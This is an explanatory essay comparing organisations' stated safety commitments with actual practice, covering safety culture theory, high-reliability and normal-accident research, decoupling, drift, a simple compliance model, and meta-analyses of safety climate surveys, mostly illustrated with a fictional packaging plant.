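# Stated and practised safety in organisations: the evidence, and how to test the difference in AI companies

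## What safety culture and safety performance mean

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that shape how an organisation's members deal with danger. Safety performance is how safely people behave, including whether they follow the rules and report faults, and how many injuries and accidents occur. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, refineries and building sites routinely declare that safety comes before production. Since the late 1980s researchers have asked how far such declarations (stated safety) match what staff do and what managers reward, fund or stop (practised safety). The same question applies to companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models, which now publish safety commitments too, though nearly all of the research comes from older industries.

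### From Chernobyl to a definition

In April 1986 an explosion destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reviewed the accident that year and used the term "safety culture" in its summary report. The psychologist Cooper (2000), in *Towards a model of safety culture*, instead traces the term to a 1987 report from the OECD's nuclear agency, but INSAG's own account seems more reliable because INSAG wrote the 1986 document. In the foreword to the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the agency's Director General conceded that the early reports had left the term's meaning open and that nobody had guidance on how to assess safety culture.

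The 1991 document defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals which ensure that nuclear safety issues are treated "as an overriding priority" and get "the attention warranted by their significance". INSAG added that attitudes are intangible but leave tangible signs, and that following good procedures mechanically is not enough. It expected everyone in the industry to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it listed signs that one could check, such as whether staff follow procedures even when quicker methods exist, whether bonuses depend on output alone, and how managers talk to staff who are worried about a delayed restart.

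INSAG described desirable practice in the present tense throughout, as if plants already worked that way, which makes its aims easy to mistake for facts. It explained in one short paragraph that these were the circumstances it hoped to promote. In later guidance on assessment, the IAEA warned that even comprehensive checks of equipment, documents and procedures would not necessarily reveal how strong a safety culture is.

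In 1986 INSAG put most of the blame for Chernobyl on the operators. Its revised report, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), kept the general conclusions but used new information to shift more of the blame to the reactor's design. It also gave deficient safety culture a larger role in the explanation. *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) quotes the revised report as finding this deficiency "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations". Researchers still disagree about whether the concept fits both accounts because it is fundamental or because it is loosely defined.

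### What people say and what they take for granted

Many accounts of safety culture borrow from the American psychologist Edgar Schein's general model of organisational culture. For example, a packaging machine in a factory might jam several times a shift, and somebody has to reach in and free it. The lock-out rule requires that person to cut the power, put a personal padlock on the switch and keep the key, so that nobody can restart the machine while their hand is inside.

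Schein's outer layer consists of artefacts, which a visitor can see or hear, such as the padlocks on their board, the signed training sheets and the way people clear a jam. Beneath it are espoused values, the things members say are important, for instance on a poster saying that no job is too urgent to do safely. The core consists of basic assumptions, which members no longer notice because they take them for granted. The National Academies' *Safety Culture*, a chapter in a US report on offshore oil and gas, describes these assumptions as something a group learns while solving its problems. In the factory, one might be that a good operator keeps the line moving.

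If members of an organisation do not notice their assumptions, they cannot report them when asked. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, therefore doubts official policies, sentences that begin "We always", and questionnaire answers as evidence of those assumptions. He collects artefacts and espoused values, guesses the assumption behind them, works out in which situations it would have to be visible, and looks there. He revises his guess and repeats the process until new data add nothing. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes Schein's advice to start by looking for conflicts between what people visibly do and the values in managers' statements, and then to ask what drives the behaviour. Dusty padlocks under a safety poster would be one such conflict.

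Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how professionals and organisations learn, drew a related distinction between an espoused theory, which is the account people give when asked how they would act, and a theory-in-use, which is the rule an observer would infer from what they then do. An operator may sincerely say that she locks out every time, when in practice she does so only if the jam looks likely to take more than a minute. People often do not know their own theory-in-use, so a mismatch between what they say and what they do is weak evidence of bad faith.

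Safety climate is what staff perceive, at a given time, about the priority that safety really has. The concept owes most to the psychologist Dov Zohar. As the National Academies summarise his account, staff infer this priority from the choices their managers make when safety and production compete, because those choices show where enforced policy departs from declared policy. If a supervisor praises whoever clears a jam fastest, the crew learns that speed matters more than lock-out, even if the posters tell them to put safety first. Researchers usually measure climate by questionnaire, and the results depend on whom they ask. Senior executives tend to see a stronger safety culture than middle managers and front-line workers do.

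### Five measures that can disagree

A firm can do well on some aspects of safety and badly on others, so it helps to distinguish five of them. The table gives fictitious figures for the plant with the jamming machine.

| Measure | How one finds out | The plant |
|---|---|---|
| What management states | Read the policy | Lock out every time, no exceptions |
| What staff perceive | Anonymous questionnaire | 60% think their supervisor would accept the delay |
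| What staff do when observed | A safety officer stands by with a checklist | Operators fit the lock for 95% of jams |
| What staff do when unobserved | Covert observation, or traces such as the power log | Operators fit the lock for 70% of jams |
| Results | Injury and accident records | No hand injuries in five years |

The observation gap is the rate of a safe behaviour when people know they are being observed, minus the rate when they do not. At this plant it is 95 minus 70, or 25 percentage points. An auditor who spent a week beside the machine would accurately report near-perfect compliance for that week. A small gap does not mean that a plant is safe. If operators fit the lock for 40% of jams whether or not they are observed, the gap is zero, but they fit it far less often than operators at this plant. The gap can also include more than the Hawthorne effect, which is the change in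 behaviour that comes from knowing one is observed. If safety officers make their rounds in the morning and the difficult jams come at night, part of the 25 points comes from the difficulty of the jams.

Workmates can nearly always see what a person does, and their reactions can enforce a practice. The Australian sociologist Hopkins (2018), in *The Use and Abuse of "Culture"*, points out that where people normally hold the handrail on stairs, a colleague's raised eyebrow is enough to make others do so. On his own campus, signs tell cyclists to dismount, but nobody does and nothing happens. "Unobserved" therefore has to mean out of sight of managers, inspectors and known researchers, rather than alone. The National Academies characterise safety culture as what people do and decide "when no one is watching". By that standard, the plant's figure is 70%, regardless of what the auditor recorded.

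Disagreement between the measures can help explain why staff skip the lock. If the written rule is strict but staff doubt that managers would wait for the lock, and rarely use it when unobserved, the firm may be decoupling, meaning it keeps formal policies for outsiders while daily work follows other rules. If staff believe their managers would gladly wait but they skip the lock anyway, the cause is something else, such as habit, pride in speed, or a padlock board at the far end of the hall.

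Results are a different kind of measure, because they depend on hazard and luck as well as on conduct. Suppose that operators at a plant clear 1,000 jams a year, 300 of them without a lock, and that each unlocked clearance carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of a crushed hand. The plant should expect 0.15 injuries a year, and has about a 47% chance of going five years without one. A stricter plant, with 50 unlocked clearances a year, would have about an 88% chance. Five years without an injury is therefore less than twice as likely at the stricter plant, which makes it weak evidence of stricter conduct. A third plant could clear 1,000 jams a year without ever using the lock, but on a machine with a risk of only 1 in 50,000 per clearance. Its chance would be about 90%, slightly higher than the stricter plant's.

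Accident records can also be a poor measure of safety. Cooper notes that accident rates can fall because an incentive scheme discourages people from reporting, and that even if there were truly no accidents, there would be no data for judging how safely people currently work. The problem is worse for process safety, the prevention of large releases, fires and explosions, because serious events are so rare that a site may run for many years without one, however its people behave.

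### The dispute over the concept

In *Perspectives on safety culture*, Glendon and Stanton reduce several layered models to a common scheme. Observable behaviour is the most accessible level, attitudes and perceptions are in the middle, and core values are the deepest level, which researchers probably need long fieldwork to study. A climate questionnaire measures the middle level at one point in time. In a scheme like this, behaviour is mainly evidence about the attitudes, perceptions and values beneath it.

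Cooper adapted his model of safety culture from the psychologist Albert Bandura. It has three elements that affect one another: the person (values, beliefs, attitudes), the behaviour, and the situation (the organisation's systems). He thinks researchers have relied too heavily on questionnaires, and he proposes an outcome they could count instead, which is the observable effort that all members put into improving safety from day to day. Researchers could record how often people challenge a colleague over an unsafe act, how fast they fix a known fault, and whether they put safety before production.

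A follower of Schein would treat an unlocked machine as a clue to a hidden assumption, whereas Cooper would count it. A manager could then move the padlock board or change the bonus and see whether the count changes. This makes Cooper's approach easier to test, but it has a weakness that the layered models warn about. If an officer with a checklist does the counting in plain view, "observable effort" is what workers do when they know they are being watched, so the count has its own observation gap.

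This reflects an older dispute about whether managers can create a culture at all. In what Glendon and Stanton call the functionalist view, managers can shape culture to serve the organisation's aims. In the interpretive view, culture emerges from all the members, and attempts to manipulate it are likely to fail. Hopkins thinks the question should be settled case by case. If workers on a site wear hard hats but not harnesses at height, and the rules require both, then it is likely that management created the habit of wearing hard hats and that the habit of going without harnesses developed within the group.

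Hopkins defines "culture" as a group's collective practices. He would keep that word but abandon "safety culture" as too confusing. Le Coze (2019), in *How safety culture can make us think*, places him at the critical end of a range of views and Cooper among the promoters at the other end. Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell (2025), in *Seeking a scientific and pragmatic approach to safety culture*, took up the call for safety scientists to drop the term.

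Their case starts with the definitions of safety culture, which tend to be lists. One list includes values and training, another adds leadership or accountability, and items such as "commitment" often have no agreed meaning either. If safety culture includes everything to do with safety, the word "culture" adds nothing. They also find a fallacy of composition in much of the research, where investigators measure policies, opinions and training, then announce a finding about the culture as a whole. When they asked people in construction "What is safety culture?", they received 516 answers, which disagreed considerably, and 6% of respondents said they deliberately avoid the term. The sample was self-selected, and the researchers claim little for it. The definition matters in practice because California's regulator for utilities already requires safety culture assessments and ties operating licences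 to them.

Disagreement about how to define safety culture does not show that there is nothing to define, and a loosely defined term can still be useful. Hopkins gives the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Describing lapses there before the explosion as "a culture of casual compliance" connected problems that might otherwise have seemed unrelated, and encouraged people to look for causes in incentives, thin supervision or poor procedures. Hopkins objects only when an investigator names the culture itself as the root cause and looks no further.

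The complaint about evidence is harder to answer. The National Academies cite three meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) for the claim that safety culture consistently influences behaviour and accidents. At least two of them, by Clarke and by Beus and colleagues, are studies of safety climate, according to their titles. Sherratt and colleagues accept that climate predicts safety performance, and consider it the only validated predictor in this area, but they object to relabelling it as culture.

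Researchers could drop the term "safety culture" and still make all the same measurements. Sherratt and colleagues want them to study the components separately, each with a method that suits it. A researcher could find out how many workers each supervisor oversees, how many hours the supervisor works and what training the supervisor has, then compare the answers with what the workers report, instead of asking workers whether their supervisor is committed to safety. Similarly, a researcher can study the lock-out rule by reading the policy, polling the crew, counting the padlocks with and without an officer present, and going through the injury log, without having to decide whether the plant has a safety culture.

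## Theories of why stated and practised safety agree or diverge

Counting padlocks can show that a crew's conduct differs from the written rule, but we need a theory to explain the difference and predict where else to expect one. Most theories of safety in organisations explain divergence. The main exception is high-reliability theory, whose supporters hold that some organisations pass on a concern for safety so thoroughly that staff act on it even when no superior is present.

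### Organisations that seem to mean it

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study high-reliability organisations, by which they meant organisations that run hazardous operations with far fewer serious failures than the hazards would suggest. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which ran a power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they relied on intensive case studies because questionnaires are of little use to researchers who do not yet know how a place works. Bourrier, in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits the group with reviving fieldwork on normal operations in hazardous organisations.

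In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) had expected Navy aircraft carriers to run strictly by the rules, with formal orders and salutes. They found that during flight operations the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had both the authority and the duty to stop all flying at once, without asking anyone. Superiors might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they would not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right. Many companies tell their workers that anyone may stop the job, but the Navy also accepted the false alarms that came with such a rule.

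The crews also checked one another constantly. A landing aircraft catches a cable on the deck with its tail hook, and before each landing four teams must set the machinery behind the cables for that aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship might listen in on the settings. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had taken 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, without a recorded loss of an aircraft from a wrong setting. Rochlin and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the Navy did not document wrong settings that somebody corrected in time. The record is therefore evidence about the system of cross-checks, but little evidence of how often individual sailors made mistakes.

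Almost the whole crew changed about every forty months, so good conduct could not have depended on a few exceptional people. Rochlin and colleagues give much of the credit to long-serving petty officers who moved between similar ships, and to continuous training, which taught newcomers the ship's norms along with their tasks.

Karl Weick, a psychologist who joined the Berkeley group, made the argument that matters most for unsupervised conduct. He was responding to a problem that the sociologist Charles Perrow (1984) posed in *Normal Accidents*. Perrow thought that some technologies require contradictory kinds of management. The people on the spot need freedom to work out what is happening when parts interact unexpectedly, but they also need to carry out set responses promptly and in unison when a fault spreads within minutes. An organisation would have to be decentralised and centralised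 at the same time, and Perrow doubted that any could be.

Weick (1987), in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, replied that a culture can do both. If training and shared stories give everyone the same premises, managers can leave decisions to the people nearest the problem, because those decisions will tend to be compatible. Suppose the night crew in the packaging plant meets a kind of jam that the lock-out rule does not cover, with no supervisor due until morning. A crew that has only memorised the rule may conclude that it does not apply, but a crew that shares the premise behind it, that nobody reaches into a machine someone else could start, will look for another way to isolate the machine.

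Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, later shifted the emphasis from premises to habits of attention, which they called collective mindfulness. People in the best of these organisations treat small faults as warnings, distrust simple explanations, keep track of what is happening on the job, prepare to recover from errors, and let decisions pass to whoever knows most. On this account, staff have to keep producing reliability, so an organisation could lose it from one year to the next without changing its policies.

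### Normal accidents, close calls and selected cases

Perrow's own theory is more pessimistic. He called an accident "normal" when it happens because a technology's parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. His leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light suggested that it had closed, and the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. As Rochlin and colleagues put it, the potential for such accidents lies in the system's design, and individual misbehaviour or negligence is not the primary cause.

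If Perrow is right, a plant's staff could fully believe in the safety policy, follow it even when unsupervised, and still have a meltdown. That would refute the claim that a good culture is enough to prevent disasters, but not Weick's claim about how people behave when nobody supervises them. The two schools have often argued as if they were answering the same question, but neither an accident nor a decade without one is good evidence of whether staff followed the policy.

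In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls, even though the United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation and so looked like an easy case for high-reliability theory. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors believing that war had begun. Sagan also found that people involved in such incidents had reasons to play them down, so the organisation learned less from its mistakes than it might have.

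A defender of high-reliability theory can reply that somebody stopped the aircraft before they took off, and that back-up arrangements are meant to catch errors late. This reply has some force for Volk Field. It is weaker against Sagan's evidence of concealment, because the theory depends on people reporting small failures candidly. The military command he studied had an excellent record and sincere commanders, but its people did not reliably pass on bad news.

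Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), who criticise both schools, also object to how the Berkeley researchers chose their cases, because the organisations were labelled "highly reliable" on the basis of their safety records. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers pick organisations because they already have the outcome to be explained. If every reliable organisation in the sample trains its staff continuously, researchers learn little from that until they check whether unreliable ones do the same. Some good records will also be due to luck, so a sample chosen this way will include organisations that were lucky rather than careful.

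Roberts adds that the group studied parts of organisations, which need not resemble the whole. One of those parts was the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which PG&E owned. Her own list of organisations that failed to operate reliably includes PG&E, because one of its gas pipelines exploded at San Bruno, California. Whatever the researchers saw at the plant did not prevent a failure elsewhere in the company.

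The objection most relevant to stated and practised safety is that staff in these organisations were almost always being watched. Rochlin later drew up criteria for counting an organisation as highly reliable. According to Roberts, one criterion is that any decline in safety or service "will be noticed and criticized almost immediately", which makes close outside scrutiny part of the definition. Inside the ship, people responsible for a task were "constantly under the critical eyes of others", as Rochlin and colleagues put it, and under a buddy system one crew member watched what another did. The researchers were guests of the Navy, and everyone on board could recognise them as outsiders.

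The best-known evidence that shared premises can replace supervision comes from workplaces with unusually heavy supervision, much of it by colleagues. Weick may still be right, but the carrier study did not compare the same sailors with and without other people listening in, so its results cannot separate conviction from the effect of being overheard. Regulation and public dread of the hazard are not shared values, but Paul Schulman and Emory Roe, in a chapter that Roberts summarises, call them critical but understudied influences on how organisations manage reliability.

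Some critics would say that the contrast between conviction and supervision is too neat. *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object* (Henriqson, Schuler and colleagues, 2014) draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault to argue that talk of safety culture presupposes agreement on values and ties each person's conduct to the organisation's norms. On this reading, workers who have absorbed the culture are supervising themselves on management's behalf. That may be so, but if a worker locks a machine off at night, the lock protects anyone reaching inside it, whether the motive is called conviction or discipline.

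It matters more whose premises people share. In *Returning to the roots of culture*, Edwards, Davey and Armstrong (2013) discuss the criticism that safety culture research rarely considers power, or the possibility of several subcultures in one organisation. A night crew, for example, might firmly share the premise that only beginners need the padlock. Weick's mechanism would then work as he describes, but it would lead the crew to reliably leave the lock off.

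### Four ways for practice to part from policy

*Institutionalized Organizations*, by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), gives the classic account of how decoupling arises. Organisations adopt many policies, job titles and procedures because regulators, customers and professional bodies expect them. Even where these do not suit the work, they bring legitimacy, which helps the organisation win contracts and licences. Following such a policy strictly would slow production, but dropping it would damage the organisation's legitimacy, so the organisation keeps the policy and avoids checking closely whether anyone follows it. For example, a big customer might demand a lock-out programme from the packaging plant. The plant writes one, appoints a coordinator and files a yearly declaration, but leaves the line supervisors' output targets unchanged.

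Decoupling can work without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupled organisations depend on good faith, with the customer trusting the managers to apply the policy and the managers trusting the supervisors. A manager acts in bad faith by telling the customer that crews use the lock while knowing that they skip it, or by choosing not to find out whether they do. Of the four processes described here, decoupling most easily turns into deceit, because the policy exists to satisfy outsiders.

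Normalisation of deviance is harder to recognise, because the people involved discuss the danger openly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers notice a result outside the range they predicted, analyse it, and find a reason to think it tolerable. They carry on and nothing bad happens. The tolerated result becomes normal, and they judge the next anomaly against it instead of the original prediction. At the packaging plant, the rollers might be meant to stop within one second of a power cut. Tests find that they take two seconds, but nobody has been hurt, so the engineers revise the standard. When tests find three seconds a year later, the engineers compare that with the revised standard instead of the original one.

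Practice can therefore match the written standard at every date, and an auditor who compared the machine with the current document would find nothing wrong. The auditor would need the first version to see how far the plant had moved. Vaughan concluded that the people she studied had largely followed their organisation's rules and believed the risk was acceptable. On that account, the process involves no bad faith, at least until somebody suppresses a doubt.

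Even the carriers show a possible first step towards divergence between stated and practised safety. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's training before deployment. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea, and Rochlin and colleagues saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher. The crew succeeded, but the referees had adapted their evaluation to compensate. A planner could easily have taken that success as proof that the two weeks were unnecessary. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy as a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that it is not ready until the situation is already dangerous. They do not report that the shorter training became the norm.

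Scott Snook (2000), a former US Army officer, used the term "practical drift" for the slow movement of local practice away from written procedure, without anyone reviewing or approving the change. Planners write rules for a whole operation, and each unit adjusts the ones that do not suit its own task. The adjustments do no harm for years because the units seldom depend closely on one another, but each unit still assumes that the others follow the written rules. Snook's book *Friendly Fire* is about two American fighter jets that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The helicopter crews had become used to entering the no-fly zone before fighters had swept it, while the fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft to be there before them.

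In the packaging plant, an operator who clears a short jam without fitting the padlock is fairly safe as long as she is standing next to the only start button. Then the firm installs a second control panel in another room. An electrician there who has read the rule sees no padlock, concludes that nobody is inside the machine, and restarts the line. Both acted sensibly from their own point of view, and neither deceived anyone.

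Drift is a problem for high-reliability theory because the two describe some of the same behaviour. A flight-deck chief told the Berkeley researchers that the job could not be done as written, so crews experimented until they found a way that worked, then trained people in it. Rochlin and colleagues regard this as learning, and say that the ship in operation is the only reliable manual. Under Snook's theory, it would be the beginning of drift. The difference is most likely whether the other units hear of the change. On a carrier, a dozen people on the same channel would notice an unfamiliar routine, whereas the fighter pilots never learned of the helicopter crews' habit. A departure from written procedure is therefore not by itself evidence of danger, and an auditor who treats it as such will misjudge some very good crews.

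Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish safety work, meaning activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. The safety of work is extremely difficult to measure, so organisations rely on evidence that safety work took place. A plant can produce 400 signed training sheets more easily than it can prove that it prevented a crushed hand. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, which may or may not also reduce injuries. Organisations still need it, they say, because a firm that did none could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough and would not be allowed to carry on its business.

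They divide safety work into four kinds, summarised in a hostile blog post, *Smoke Screen Safety*. Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders, administrative safety work sets and follows rules, and physical safety work changes the workplace itself. The post objects that safety is none of these things and means helping people to tackle risk. This objection concerns what safety staff should do and does not refute the description of what they actually do.

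Fieldwork gives the description some support. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work, and struggled to get physical changes made. Line managers' aims took priority over the professionals' advice. The professionals often could not say what a given task was meant to achieve, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate deception, since a deceiver would know what the paperwork was for. However, two of the three researchers had devised the theory, so an independent replication would be useful.

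To identify which process is at work in a plant, an investigator could start by finding out who knows that the crew clears jams without locking out the machine. If managers know and tell customers otherwise, the plant has decoupled its policy from its work, and in bad faith. If engineers and managers know and have documented why it is acceptable, normalisation is more likely. If the crew knows but the electricians plan their work as if the machine were locked out for every jam, the practice has drifted. If nobody above the crew knows because everyone has been looking at the training sheets, safety work has replaced checking the machine. Several of these processes can occur in a plant at once.

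### A small model of compliance

None of these theories predicts how much conduct will change when an observer leaves. A simple model makes the question more exact. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and real people do not consciously make such calculations.

A person follows a safety rule when

v + q·s ≥ c

Here v is the value the person places on the safe act itself, q is the chance that someone with the power to punish sees a lapse, s is the penalty for it, and c is the time, effort or output the person gives up by complying. The value of q is 1 when an inspector stands beside the machine and 0 when no one can find out about a lapse. If q is 0, the penalty has no effect, and the person complies only if v is at least c.

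A second hypothetical packaging plant has 100 operators, with c = 10 and s = 6. Fifty of them value the lock enough to fit it whether or not they are observed (v is 14 for thirty of them and 11 for the other twenty). Another thirty have a v of 4, so they fit it only when detection is certain, since 4 + 6 just reaches 10. The last twenty have a v of 2 and never fit it. Compliance is 80% when observed and 50% when unobserved, an observation gap of 30 percentage points. The table shows the effect of changing one or two of the numbers.

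| Change | Observed | Unobserved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 6, c = 10) | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Heavier penalty (s = 8) | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Tight deadline (c = 12) | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| Tight deadline and heavier penalty (c = 12, s = 8) | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| Padlocks next to the machine (c = 4) | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| The thirty come to value the lock (their v = 10) | 80% | 80% | 0 |

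A heavier penalty raises observed compliance to 100% but does not change unobserved compliance. A firm with strict supervisors and severe sanctions could therefore appear to have a strong safety culture, and an inspector would report perfect conduct, while half the staff still skipped the lock when alone. Penalties do help wherever q is above zero. For example, if the machine keeps a power log and managers read it, the night shift is no longer unobserved in the model's sense.

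A tight deadline raises c, because a minute spent on the lock matters more when the order is late. In the table, a tight deadline lowers both observed and unobserved compliance and narrows the gap between them, so a shrinking gap can mean that compliance has got worse. Suppose managers notice the drop in observed compliance and respond with the heavier penalty. Observed compliance returns to 80%, where it started, and they may think they have solved the problem, although unobserved compliance has fallen from 50% to 30%.

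The theories differ on which of the four numbers changes. Weick's shared premises raise v, as in the last row. Normalisation of deviance lowers v, because each uneventful shortcut makes the lock look less necessary. In a decoupled plant, s is large on paper but close to zero in practice, while the output target keeps c high. Safety work can leave all four numbers unchanged, or raise c if every lock-out now requires a form.

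The model allows two explanations for the carriers' excellent safety record. Sailors may have cared so much about the safe act that v exceeded c, or they may have known that a shipmate would see any lapse, so that q was always near 1. Both lead to the same record as long as the shipmates keep watching.

The model holds v fixed when the other numbers change, which may be wrong. Operators who see constant checking as a sign of distrust might come to care less about the lock for its own sake. A heavier penalty would then make unobserved conduct worse instead of leaving it unchanged.

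## Surveys: what staff say about safety and what follows

An operator may be reluctant to tell a researcher that she skips the lock at night, but willing to describe how her supervisor reacts to a late order. Safety climate questionnaires rely on this willingness, with most questions covering what managers reward, punish and tolerate, and fewer covering how much staff themselves value working safely. More than a hundred studies have compared answers to these questionnaires with behaviour or injuries.

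### From answers to a score

In a questionnaire, staff rate statements, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) distinguishes universal scales, which would suit any workplace, from industry-specific ones. "Safety is given a high priority by management" is a universal statement, while "Company management cares more about on-time delivery than my safety" comes from a scale for the trucking industry. The researcher reverses the scores for negative statements, such as the trucking one, then averages each person's answers.

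That average is one person's view. To treat it as the climate of a crew, researchers first check that the crew broadly agrees. A common index for a single statement is

agreement = 1 − (variance of the crew's answers ÷ variance of evenly spread answers)

Answers spread evenly across a five-point scale have a variance of 2. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) gives .70 as an acceptable level of agreement.

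Suppose ten operators at the packaging plant rate the statement "My supervisor would accept a delay for the lock". If two choose 3, six choose 4 and two choose 5, the mean is 4 and the agreement is .78. If the five on the day shift all choose 5 and the five on the night shift all choose 3, the mean is still 4, but the agreement falls to .44. In the second case, the researcher should score the shifts separately. A company that publishes only its overall average could hide a poor climate on the shift that managers see least.

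### What the pooled studies found

Christian and colleagues pooled 90 studies of what predicts safe behaviour and accidents, and Jiang and colleagues later pooled 120 samples with 81,213 people. Clarke did another meta-analysis in *The relationship between safety climate and safety performance* (2006), as did Beus, Payne and colleagues in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010). Both paid particular attention to whether the injuries came before or after the survey.

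All four report correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, whatever the cause. A negative correlation between safety climate and injuries means that a better climate goes with fewer injuries.

| Meta-analysis | Whose climate score | Outcome | Samples | Corrected correlation | Share of variance |
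|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Individuals and groups | Accidents before the survey | 25 | −.22 | 5% |
| Clarke | Individuals and groups | Accidents after the survey | 6 | −.33 or −.35 | 11–12% |
| Christian and colleagues | Individuals | Safe behaviour | 31 | .49 | 24% |
| Christian and colleagues | Groups | Safe behaviour | 10 | .51 | 26% |
| Christian and colleagues | Individuals | Accidents and injuries | 27 | −.14 | 2% |
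| Christian and colleagues | Groups | Accidents and injuries | 13 | −.39 | 15% |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups | Injuries before the survey | 10 | −.29 | 8% |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups | Injuries after the survey | 11 | −.24 | 6% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Individuals | Safe behaviour | 86 | .49 | 24% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Individuals | Accidents and injuries | 47 | −.14 | 2% |

Clarke's second figure appears twice because Beus and colleagues quote it as −.33 and Jiang and colleagues as −.35. Jiang and colleagues searched the reference lists of the earlier meta-analyses, so their studies probably overlap with Christian's. The close match between Jiang's figures and Christian's is therefore weaker evidence than a match between independent sets of studies would be.

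"Corrected" means the researchers adjusted for random error in the questionnaires, because such error weakens correlations. In Christian and colleagues' data, the adjustment raised the correlation between individuals' climate scores and their behaviour from .39 to .49. The higher figure estimates how strongly climate and behaviour would correlate if both were measured perfectly. A manager using a real questionnaire would see a correlation of about .39, which means climate scores account for about 15% of the variance in behaviour.

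Climate therefore has a fairly strong link with behaviour and a much weaker one with injuries, at least for individuals. Rare events produce small correlations even when the effect is large, so 2% of the variance is not necessarily negligible. Imagine a company where 500 people work under a good climate and 500 under a bad one, and 2% of the first group and 6% of the second are injured in a year. The risk is three times as high under the bad climate, yet the correlation is only about −.10, or 1% of the variance, because most people in both groups escape injury. Climate can thus matter a good deal even when the correlation is weak, but one person's answers can't be used to predict whether that person will get hurt.

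The correlations may be stronger for groups partly because a group has more injuries to count than one person does. Beus and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the main reason is that shared perceptions have more influence than private ones. The evidence on groups is also thinner, since Christian's figure of −.39 comes from 421 groups, while the figure for individuals comes from 27,639 people.

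Safe behaviour in these studies includes compliance, such as fitting the lock, and participation, such as volunteering for a safety meeting or helping a colleague with a hazard. For groups, Christian and colleagues found a correlation of .59 between climate and participation, and .40 between climate and compliance. The two estimates are imprecise enough that the true values could be equal. If the difference is real, climate scores are a better guide to whether people do voluntary safety work than to whether they follow the rules.

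Jiang and colleagues examined whether a questionnaire should mention the hazards of a particular industry. Industry-specific questionnaires had a slightly stronger link with behaviour than universal ones (.53 against .47). Universal questionnaires had a stronger link with errors, near misses and similar events (−.32 against −.09). The researchers could not establish a difference for accidents and injuries. The comparison is rough because they counted a questionnaire as industry-specific if it contained any contextual wording.

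### Who reports, and in what order

Operators who like their employer may agree both that management cares about safety and that they always fit the padlock, so the two answers could correlate even if they rarely fit it. This is a serious worry because workers themselves reported 92% of the individual-level measures of behaviour and injury that Christian and colleagues examined.

Christian and colleagues checked whether self-reports inflate the results. For the behaviour of individuals, they had 30 samples with self-reports and only one with observers or records, which is too few for a test. For groups, climate correlated at .59 with behaviour that workers reported and at .69 with behaviour that came from records or outside observers. Group climate also correlated more strongly with injuries in medical or regulatory records (−.42) than with self-reported injuries (−.21). They cautiously conclude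 that self-reports may not exaggerate the link and may even understate it.

The evidence for this conclusion is limited, because the figure of .69 comes from three samples with 93 groups in all. Christian and colleagues also do not distinguish between observers workers could see and any they could not, so the figure may not hold for unobserved behaviour.

Companies' own reports have a similar weakness. Smith and Wadsworth's *Safety culture, advice and performance* found that UK organisations with better climate scores also had better safety performance, but the performance measure was a questionnaire that someone completed on each organisation's behalf.

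Injuries can also affect the climate that a survey measures. If a workmate loses a finger, the crew is likely to think less of management's commitment, and a survey the next month will record a poorer climate. Many researchers nevertheless asked about past injuries and treated them as an effect of climate. Beus and colleagues sorted the studies by whether they counted injuries before or after the survey. Past injuries predicted a group's climate slightly better (−.29) than climate predicted its later injuries (−.24), so influence probably runs both ways. For individuals, they found 32 samples that counted injuries before the survey and just one study, of 49 workers, that counted them afterwards.

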